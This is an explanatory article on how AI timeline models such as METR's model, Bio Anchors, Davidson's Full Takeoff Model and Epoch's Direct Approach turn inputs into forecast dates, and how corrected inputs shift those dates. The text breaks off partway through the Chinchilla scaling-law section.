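# Errors in AI timeline models and their effect on forecast dates

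## How a timeline model produces a date and a probability

An AI timeline model is a set of formulas, usually written as a computer program, that uses estimates about AI to forecast when AI systems will reach a stated ability. The estimates may cover the computing power used in training, the pace of research, or existing systems' test results. The model produces a range of dates with probabilities, but most people hear only the headline date, a single year or month. Because the formulas and code are public, outsiders can check them, and several have found mistakes. Correcting the mistakes has made some forecasts later and others earlier.

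Timeline models differ considerably in how many inputs they take, but they follow much the same steps. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight adjustable inputs, while the AI Futures Model, which it simplifies, has 33. METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do.

### From a milestone to a date

The modeller first chooses and defines a milestone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses an AI that can do software tasks which take a person a month of working time (167 hours). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model that accompanied the scenario AI 2027, uses a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

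The modeller then needs a quantity that is measurable today and rises towards the milestone. One candidate is effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. A training run's effective compute is the compute that the methods of a reference year would have needed for the same result. If new methods need only a fifth of the compute, effective compute rises fivefold on the same hardware. METR assumes that in early 2026 compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

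The other common candidate is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran each AI about eight times on the same tasks, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each AI's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so an AI has a 50% chance of success on a task whose length t equals h. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a more general definition. If p(t) is the AI's success rate on tasks that take people a time t, its horizon at success rate q is the t at which p(t) = q.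 A time horizon is therefore a statistical estimate, and fitting a different curve to the same results can give a different horizon.

Three numbers remain: the present level of the quantity, its doubling time (the time it takes to double) and the level that corresponds to the milestone. A quantity that starts at a present level L and doubles every D months stands at L × 2^(t/D) after t months. Setting that equal to the required level and solving for t gives the basic formula:

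time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm simply counts doublings. An eightfold gap takes three of them, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The formula can be applied to figures from Kwa and colleagues. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The target of 167 hours is 91 times longer, or 6.5 doublings. At their estimate of 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, so counting from o3's release in spring 2025 gives a date at the end of 2028. Their own central estimate is mid-2029 because they extended the line fitted through all the leading systems since 2019, and o3 was above that line. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to take the present level from o3 or from the line.

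*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) starts from the same method and then lists what that method omits. Growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research that improves it, and doublings may become easier as horizons lengthen. A single line of algebra can't handle these effects, so the program moves forward in small time steps, recalculates the growth rate at each step, and stops when the quantity passes the required level.

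### What an error in each input costs

Suppose the present time horizon is 2 hours, the milestone requires a time horizon of 128 hours, and the doubling time is 6 months. The table shows how the wait changes if one of these numbers is wrong.

| True values | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 6 | 6 months | 3 years |
| Present level is 1 hour | 7 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
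| Required level is 256 hours | 7 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| Doubling time is 9 months | 6 | 9 months | 4.5 years |
| Doubling time is 12 months | 6 | 12 months | 6 years |

A twofold error in either the current level or the level the milestone requires moves the forecast date by one doubling time, however far away the milestone is. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait by the same proportion.

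This is why forecasters can differ enormously about the required level and still give dates within a few years of each other. Lifland puts the horizon that a superhuman coder needs at ten working years, and Jurkovic puts it at one and a half working months. That difference of about eightyfold is 6.3 doublings, which would take a little over two years with steady growth at their middle estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. Requiring more reliability also adds doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if AI completes tasks of a certain length half the time today, it will complete them 80% of the time after two more doublings, or 14 months.

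*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes two doubling times from METR's updated measurements, 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. Switching from the longer to the shorter cuts the predicted time to every milestone by a third.

Kwa and colleagues find this arithmetic somewhat reassuring, because a tenfold error in all their horizons would amount to 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at their rate. They also trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every AI's result. Both points assume that the error is about the same for old and new systems. If a fault overstates the horizons of recent systems by a larger factor than those of early ones, the trend line will be too steep and the estimated doubling time too short.

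### From one date to a probability

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so modellers give a range for each and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each input from its range, computes a date, and repeats this thousands of times. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, gave the doubling time an 80% chance of lying between 2.5 and 9 months. They treated it as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, a little under 5 months.

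The probability that the milestone comes by 2030 is the share of runs that reach it by 2030. The median arrival date is the date by which half the runs have reached it. The random draws add some noise to these results. Lifland warned that with 5,000 runs per test, differences of a month or two between medians mean little.

The spread of dates also depends on what the modeller allows to vary. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks of a workday, a workweek and longer, and resamples the AI systems behind the trend 10,000 times. Its bands show the variation between those systems. The paper acknowledges that they leave out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues obtained an 80% range only about two years wide. They add that most of their real uncertainty lies outside this calculation, in whether the trend will continue and whether results on their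 tasks carry over to ordinary work.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg state in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the calculation cannot fully include the chance that it is itself flawed. Some forecasters therefore publish a second set of numbers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the raw outputs of its models separately from "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecasters adjust for whatever they think the model misses.

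### Which date becomes the headline

One model can produce several different dates. The headline date is usually the median arrival date. The modal year, the single year in which arrival is most likely, is often earlier, because arrival can't be in the past but could be decades away, and those late possibilities pull the median later. In one version of the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland's median was August 2027 and his modal year was 2026.

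A modeller can also set every input to its median and run the model once. AI Futures Project notes that the result sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations. Suppose that two obstacles must be overcome one after the other to reach the milestone, and that each takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal chance. The median for each is 2 years, so the run at median inputs gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and the median of these is 7. It is higher because one slow obstacle is enough to cause a long delay, and the chance that at least one of the two is slow is five in nine.

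The two dates coincide if a program only multiplies independent lognormal inputs. They differ when it adds skewed waiting times, as here. They also differ when it picks at random between two shapes of growth curve, because there is no "median shape" to use in the single run.

An illustrative story also has a date, because it must be set in a particular year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the lead author's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. AI Futures Project later complained that several newspapers had compared this old modal year with a new model's date at median inputs, so part of the change they reported came from comparing two different statistics.

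### Five kinds of flaw

Ord and colleagues divide the ways a risk calculation can fail into faults of theory, of model and of calculation. They found the more usual division, between uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its parameters, too crude, because it has no place for mistakes that people make without knowing it. For timeline models a slightly finer sorting is handy:

- A coding error makes the program do something its authors did not intend. Example: the code treats a doubling time of 6 months as 6 weeks.
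- An unsuitable functional form is the wrong type of equation for the trend. Example: a straight line through test scores that carries on past 100%.
- A wrong input estimate is a bad number in a sound equation. Example: the modeller enters 6 months where the evidence supports 9.
- An error in the underlying measurement lies in the data from which an input comes. Example: the people who timed the tasks were slow, and a "two-hour" task really takes one hour.
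- Mishandled uncertainty means ranges that are missing, too narrow or wrongly combined. Example: the program fixes the required level at 128 hours although nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

None of these errors is unique to AI forecasting. Examples in Ord and colleagues include a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric, and the human chromosome count, which biologists put at 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. The kinds of error can also overlap, since a faulty measurement usually becomes a wrong input. It makes sense to name a flaw after where it starts, because that is where someone has to fix it.

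People often disagree mainly about whether something is a flaw at all. In an outright mistake, the program doesn't do what its authors intended, or a number doesn't match its source, and the authors will normally concede this once they see it. A disputable choice is one that informed people can defend either way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 131-day doubling time on the ground that it better covers the years in which researchers have used advanced AI in their work. A critic could prefer 196 days because the longer series rests on more history. Neither choice would be an error, but the forecast waits would differ by a third.

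A formula can imply an assumption that the modellers never noticed they were making, which makes it hard to classify as a mistake or a modelling choice. When a critic points it out, they may call it a mistake or decide on reflection that they agree with it. The size of its effect on the date doesn't resolve the question, because a defensible choice may shift the result by a decade and a coding slip by only a week. Lifland told AXRP that heavy reliance on intuition is unavoidable until forecasters agree more closely on which trend to extend, how to extend it and what level counts as the milestone.

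### Two ways to test a model

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. In a simple version, Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks and found that the 2023–2025 trend agreed with the trend since 2019. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its line only to AI systems released before a chosen date and compares the projection with later systems, but cautions that this cannot validate the future path. Two curves may match the past equally well and then diverge. Some models also have hardly any history to match. METR judged a backcast of its 2026 model probably infeasible because the model is mainly about AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

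A sensitivity analysis changes one input or assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. In METR's model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. The inputs that delay it most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly added capability turns into automated work. Setting the first input near the top of its range moves the median to 2034. The relative weight of human labour and compute has only a modest effect.

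Varying the inputs can also expose numerical faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns users of GATE, its economic model of AI automation, that surprising outputs may come from failures in the program's optimisation. It suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change substantially. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own inputs, and offers a 10,000-sample Monte Carlo analysis and an analysis of which parameters matter most. But changing the inputs doesn't change the equations, so an unsuitable functional form will remain in every run unless someone tries a different equation.

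## Input errors in two compute-based models, Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

Two influential timeline models forecast AI from the growth of computing power. Bio Anchors, released in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a median arrival date for transformative AI of about 2050. The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson wrote for the same foundation in 2023, gave a date around 2040. Newer measurements of the inputs bring Davidson's date to about 2030 and have much the same effect on Cotra's. People disagree about which inputs were wrong and whether better inputs would have been enough to fix the forecasts, but nobody blamed the code.

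In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

Bio Anchors estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and the year a developer could first afford it. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

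Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Her six answers are the "anchors" in the model's name, and she gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists them as follows.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
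| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As above, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

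The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm. The other four anchors need a formula:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra assumed that a transformative AI does about as much computation per subjective second as a brain. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

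The middle factor is the effective horizon length, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished system can do. A model that learns by guessing the next word gets feedback within a second or so, while a model that learns only from the outcome of long projects may not get it for weeks. Cotra called this length her largest source of uncertainty. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds, which is why the neural network anchor has three versions.

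The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The three lowest anchors hold 30% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor, which comes next, brings the total to 60%, so the halfway point lies a little above the medium-horizon median. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the combined median as 10^35 FLOP in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which is 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above the compute used to train GPT-3.

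Three trends close the gap:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

Cotra also expected a faster build-up between 2020 and 2025. For each year, the model calculates the largest training run a developer could afford and the share of the anchors' combined distribution that falls at or below that size. After adjusting for better algorithms, the model treats this share as the probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year. The result was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

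Ajeya Cotra announced Bio Anchors in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs and that there might well be errors.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. These were personal estimates, not the output of a new run of the model, but several of her reasons concern the model's inputs.

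The reason she ranked first was that she had lowered the bar for what the AI must be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the more general system. AI research also seemed easier to learn with quick feedback, so she gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She now expected investment, and help from AI itself, to make hardware and algorithms improve faster than her simple trend lines implied.

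The clearest input error on her list was in the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, showed that her starting figure was nearly ten times too low. Because the error was in the starting level and not the growth rate, it shifts the forecast by a fixed amount of time. At the growth rates listed above, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

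### The algorithmic progress estimate

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with what happened in the following years. He found that progress did come mainly from larger training runs, and that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which amounts to a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of threefold. She also left out the length of training runs, which was a smaller error.

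Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained the best open-source image classifiers of 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra also drew on a colleague's summary of a 2013 survey by Grace, which covered six fields and suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

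She then slowed these rates, moving from 16 months to between two and three years. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, because no such system exists to measure, and it might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her estimate.

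Alexander argues that the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier is an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the compute savings on it. Far more savings remain at the frontier, where companies are trying to do things no system has done before.

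The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year is rough. John Crox, who used it to correct Davidson's model, lists Epoch AI's reservations about it: the data points are few, they combine different tests, and the method can't separate better algorithms from better training data. Crox adds that algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on compute, because an improvement that helps one generation of models may do little for the next.

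### Working the division

If the gap is G orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes G/g years, where g is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. This is the doubling formula from the previous section with factors of ten instead of doublings.

Cotra's three rates from 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year, using the middle of her range for algorithms. At that rate, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 31 years (12 divided by log₁₀ 2.5, or roughly 0.39). Counting from 2020 gives 2051, within a year of the published median. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores the fast build-up before 2025 and the later ceilings, but it still shows how far each correction moves the forecast date.

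| Growth rates used | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years for 12 orders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates from 2025 | 2.5-fold | 0.39 | 31 | 2051 |
| Algorithms changed to 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 0.75 | 16 | 2036 |
| Physical compute changed to 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.68 | 18 | 2038 |
| Both changed | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

The new figures for physical compute and algorithms are the Epoch AI estimates that Alexander quotes. Changing the algorithmic rate alone brings the forecast date forward by 15 years, which supports his view that this input caused most of the error. But changing physical compute alone brings it forward by 13 years. Cotra expected rapid growth up to 2025 and may well have been close on spending and prices for that period. Her assumption of a slowdown after 2025 delays the forecast date by nearly as much as the error in algorithms.

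Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which doesn't fit this arithmetic. Cotra's later rates give 2.5-fold growth, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's original model. Alexander may have included the build-up that Cotra expected before 2025, or he may have mistakenly used 3.6 because it is his figure for Epoch AI's measured growth in physical compute. With 3.6-fold growth throughout, the division would give 2042, a decade before Cotra's published median.

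The forecast date is also sensitive to the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The next table keeps growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold a year and varies only the algorithmic rate.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves every | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, middle of her range | 30 months | 1.3-fold | 2038 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 2035 |
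| Epoch AI | 8 months | 3-fold | 2032 |
| METR's assumption for early 2026 | 5 months | 5-fold | 2030 |
| Crox's example of a faster rate | 4 months | 10-fold | 2028 |

Crox presents the tenfold rate only as a possibility if the training methods behind reasoning models speed up progress. METR pairs its fivefold figure with slower growth in physical compute, so its total of 13-fold a year is close to Epoch AI's 10.7-fold. The two divide that growth very differently between hardware and software. A milestone's date depends only on the total while both parts keep growing, but the split matters if one stops, for example because companies run out of money for larger data centres.

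Bio Anchors uses single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed this out and concluded that the model was overconfident. The calculation supports him: with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, a yearly gain from algorithms of 1.3-fold gives a date of 2051, and a threefold gain gives 2036. Readers could change the inputs, but the report's published probabilities didn't include this spread. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median.

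### The case against the structure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that no choice of inputs could make Bio Anchors reliable, and argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021). He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new technique to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to the invention of the aeroplane. Nobody could build one in 1900 and people could in 1920, and a steady rate of efficiency gains doesn't describe that change. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander's *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) mentions Yudkowsky's half-serious offer of even odds on 2030.

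Alexander replied in 2026 that the new technique hasn't appeared, and that larger training runs have kept producing roughly the improvements that the trends predicted. He counts only two sharp changes in the trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when companies started to let models compute for longer before answering. Alexander thinks this second change is too small to explain a 20-year error.

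He concedes part of Yudkowsky's argument. If the known methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, many people would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones, and they would probably find some. This is a reason to expect an earlier date than the model gives, whatever its inputs. Cotra had similarly thought that the model understated the probability of arrival at distant dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

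Commenters on Cotra's 2022 update discussed a more technical error. Cotra had assumed that the training data a network needs grows as N^0.8, where N is its number of parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that data should grow in proportion to N to make the best use of compute. Bio Anchors sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then calculates how much data a network of that size needs, so the correction raises the compute requirement and makes the forecast date later. One commenter found this absurd, since the paper had shown developers how to train better models for the same money, and it is reasonable to suspect the equations when an improvement in training methods makes the forecast later. Another commenter explained that the finding raises the compute needed to train a network of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

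Others questioned combining the anchors. The combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, so Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), doubted that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* he objected mainly to what he called its ecumenical approach, which takes a weighted average of the anchors. A weighted average suits anchors that are rival theories, of which at most one is right. If they are all rough measurements of the same quantity, the usual method is to combine them into a single narrower estimate, giving the most weight to the most precise ones.

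The choice of anchors made little difference to the median. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result because the extreme anchors cancel out. He isn't sure whether this shows good design or good luck. The extreme anchors did affect the probability the report gave to very early and very late dates.

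In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but defends the report for the limits it sets on plausible dates rather than for its exact median. If current forecasts are about right, though, the published numbers were least accurate at the early limit.

A reader who reviewed Cotra's 2020 announcement defends the model's structure, comparing the report to a climate model because people can argue about one input at a time. The reviewer already believed that Cotra's compute requirement was too high and might fall faster than she projected. Someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can enter a much higher requirement and replace the trend for algorithms with one for data collection. This flexibility is a good reason to build such models, but it also means that the structure rules out very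 little and the forecast depends mostly on the choice of inputs.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a related complaint that such an elaborate model might depend on just one or two numbers. He was mainly thinking of Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computation, and mentioned the algorithms estimate almost in passing. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the model might depend on so few numbers.

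Blaming the miss on one bad input also assumes that Cotra would have left the other inputs alone. If her first calculation had given 2036, she might have revised the others until the date looked more reasonable. Nobody can test this, but she did write in 2022 that her social circle pushed her towards shorter timelines, and that large revisions would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to change her mind slowly.

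No one has confirmed the corrected date, since transformative AI as Cotra defines it hasn't arrived. Alexander defends the corrected calculation on the grounds that it agrees with what forecasters now expect, but many of those forecasters rely on the same growth figures. The measurements show that Cotra's growth rates were too low for the years since 2020, but they can't establish that 10^35 FLOP is the right requirement, the part of the model Yudkowsky distrusted most.

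### What the Full Takeoff Model added

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes Davidson's Full Takeoff Model as using Cotra's Bio Anchors method to set the training compute required for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here an AI that can do every cognitive task). Any error in the anchors therefore carried over into Davidson's model.

Davidson's additions to Bio Anchors, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), concern the years before AGI. In Bio Anchors, AI does not affect the pace of research until someone trains a transformative system. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks before then, including tasks in AI research and chip design, and investors spend more as they see AGI approaching.

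The Full Takeoff Model links compute to automation through the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and that needed to train an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess for this ratio was 10,000. He estimated that an AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 100 times as much effective compute as one that can do 1%. If AGI requires 10^36 FLOP, the 20% AI requires 10^32 and the 1% AI requires 10^30.

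At each step of the simulation, the largest training run so far determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share, together with human researchers and the available computing power, determines how much research gets done. The research makes algorithms and chips more efficient, so the next run has more effective compute and automates more tasks. At a point Davidson calls "wake-up", people see that advanced AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year and investment rises sharply. In the version Open Philanthropy published, the median time to go from 20% to 100% of tasks is three years.

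Alexander writes that these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox, who used the interactive version, gives the original date as about 2040. That version runs once on a chosen set of inputs, so his date probably differs from 2053 because it comes from a single run rather than the median of many.

### Which parameters Crox corrected

The AI Futures Project, defending its AI 2027 model against a critic, said that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model had been far off on some key parameters and that fixing the error moves the model's median from about 2040 to about 2030. It gave this as an example of how normal such mistakes are in a young field and didn't name the parameters.

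The fuller account is almost certainly Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025). It gives the same two dates, and someone commenting under the post thanks Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures authors, for passing it on. Crox thanks Davidson for discussion and suggestions, so Davidson knew of the work. These are the main settings Crox changed.

| Parameter | Original value | Crox's value |
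|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of chips used for training | 55% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in resources for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in staff and compute for software research | 18% | 140% |
| Effective compute needed for AGI | 10^36 FLOP | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |

The first three rows bring the model into line with Epoch AI's growth figures. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, but the original settings gave 2.5-fold. Crox calculated the software row backwards from Epoch AI's finding that software improved threefold a year, rather than measuring staff or budgets. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so research input has to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce a threefold improvement (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

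The last row depends on a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, which on Davidson's original scale is three orders of magnitude too little to automate even 1% of tasks. Crox thought this implausible. METR had found that AI systems of that time scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given four hours. Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers also suggested that software engineering would be the first part of their work that AI would automate.

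He estimated that the systems of 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research, with 2.5% as his central figure. He kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude in compute between 1% and 100% automation, but moved the whole scale down until 2.5% matched those systems. This puts full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's requirement.

Crox reports the effect of each change:

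- The growth figures alone move full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034.
- The lower requirement alone moves it to 2032.
- Both together move it to late 2028.

The separate reductions add up to more than the combined reduction, because narrowing the compute gap removes fewer years when growth is fast. Simple division gives a similar result. If compute starts at 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 and grows 12-fold a year, it reaches the original requirement in a little over eight years and the lower one in about five.

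Alexander's retrospective attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures alone. According to Crox, those figures move the date only to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. He calls the first change straightforward and the second "more debatable". In the previous section's terms, the original growth rates were a wrong input that better data exposed, while the new requirement is closer to a disputable choice. METR's tests measured performance on selected, self-contained problems, but Crox needed the share of all AI research, by value, that companies could hand over to AI. He says this share is hard to ground in data and that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the result substantially.

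If Crox is right about the lower requirement, Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP in Bio Anchors was roughly two orders of magnitude too high, even after adjusting for the fact that her figure assumes 2020 algorithms and his assumes 2022 algorithms. At her original growth rates, that is a difference of about five years. Alexander thinks that Cotra's anchors have held up well, which is compatible with Crox's diagnosis only if the 2024 evidence about the requirement is weaker than Crox believes.

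Crox's headline date of about 2030 is later than the date from his corrected run because it is the mean of three scenarios, which he worked out mostly in spreadsheets. The AI Futures authors mistakenly call it a median. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive one reaches it in 2026, assuming that AI already does 10% of research tasks, the remaining gap is smaller and growth never slows. The conservative one reaches it in 2035, assuming that AI does 1% of research tasks today, the gap is eight orders of magnitude and growth slows severely.

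Some criticisms of Davidson's model imply later dates. Trent Kannegieter's review of the original report, which Davidson encouraged him to publish, gives five arguments for a later median. Crox points out that the model allows a year for a new chip design to reach production but lets developers train and deploy new AI systems instantly. Correcting this omission would also push the forecast later. He also expects physical limits to start slowing the growth of training runs after about 2030. He estimates these limits at about 10^29 FLOP of physical compute for energy supply, 10^30 for data, and 10^31 for communication inside data centres. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25, so training runs could grow by between four and six orders of magnitude before reaching these limits.

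## Epoch's Direct Approach and the flawed scaling-law fit it relied on

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, estimates the compute needed to train a transformative AI and then the year a developer could afford it. Bio Anchors does the same, but the Direct Approach bases its compute requirement on the measured performance of language models instead of on the brain. It relies on a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to those measurements in 2022, and their fit turned out to be faulty. Using corrected values in one version of the model moves its median arrival date from 2054 to 2044.

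### How loss becomes a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert can't tell an AI's scientific papers from a scientist's, the AI must be at least as good at producing them. Perfect imitation would take infinite compute, so the model estimates how much text an expert would have to read to tell the two apart.

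At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. The difference between a model's loss and the irreducible loss measures how far its probabilities are from those of human writing.

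This difference also determines how fast a judge can gather evidence. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds on whether a text is human or AI. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities for that token. If the text is human, the natural logarithm of the odds that it is human rises by an average of L − E per token, where L is the AI's loss and E is the irreducible loss. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.2. A judge who stops when 90% sure is wrong one time in ten, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76, by the end.

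Human judges miss much of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, s. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. The number of tokens needed for 90% confidence, which they call the AI's k-performance, is then:

k = s × 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The next step is to predict the loss from the compute used in training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more training text. They answered the question in three ways, and the third was to fit a formula to the final losses:

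L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training, and E is the irreducible loss.
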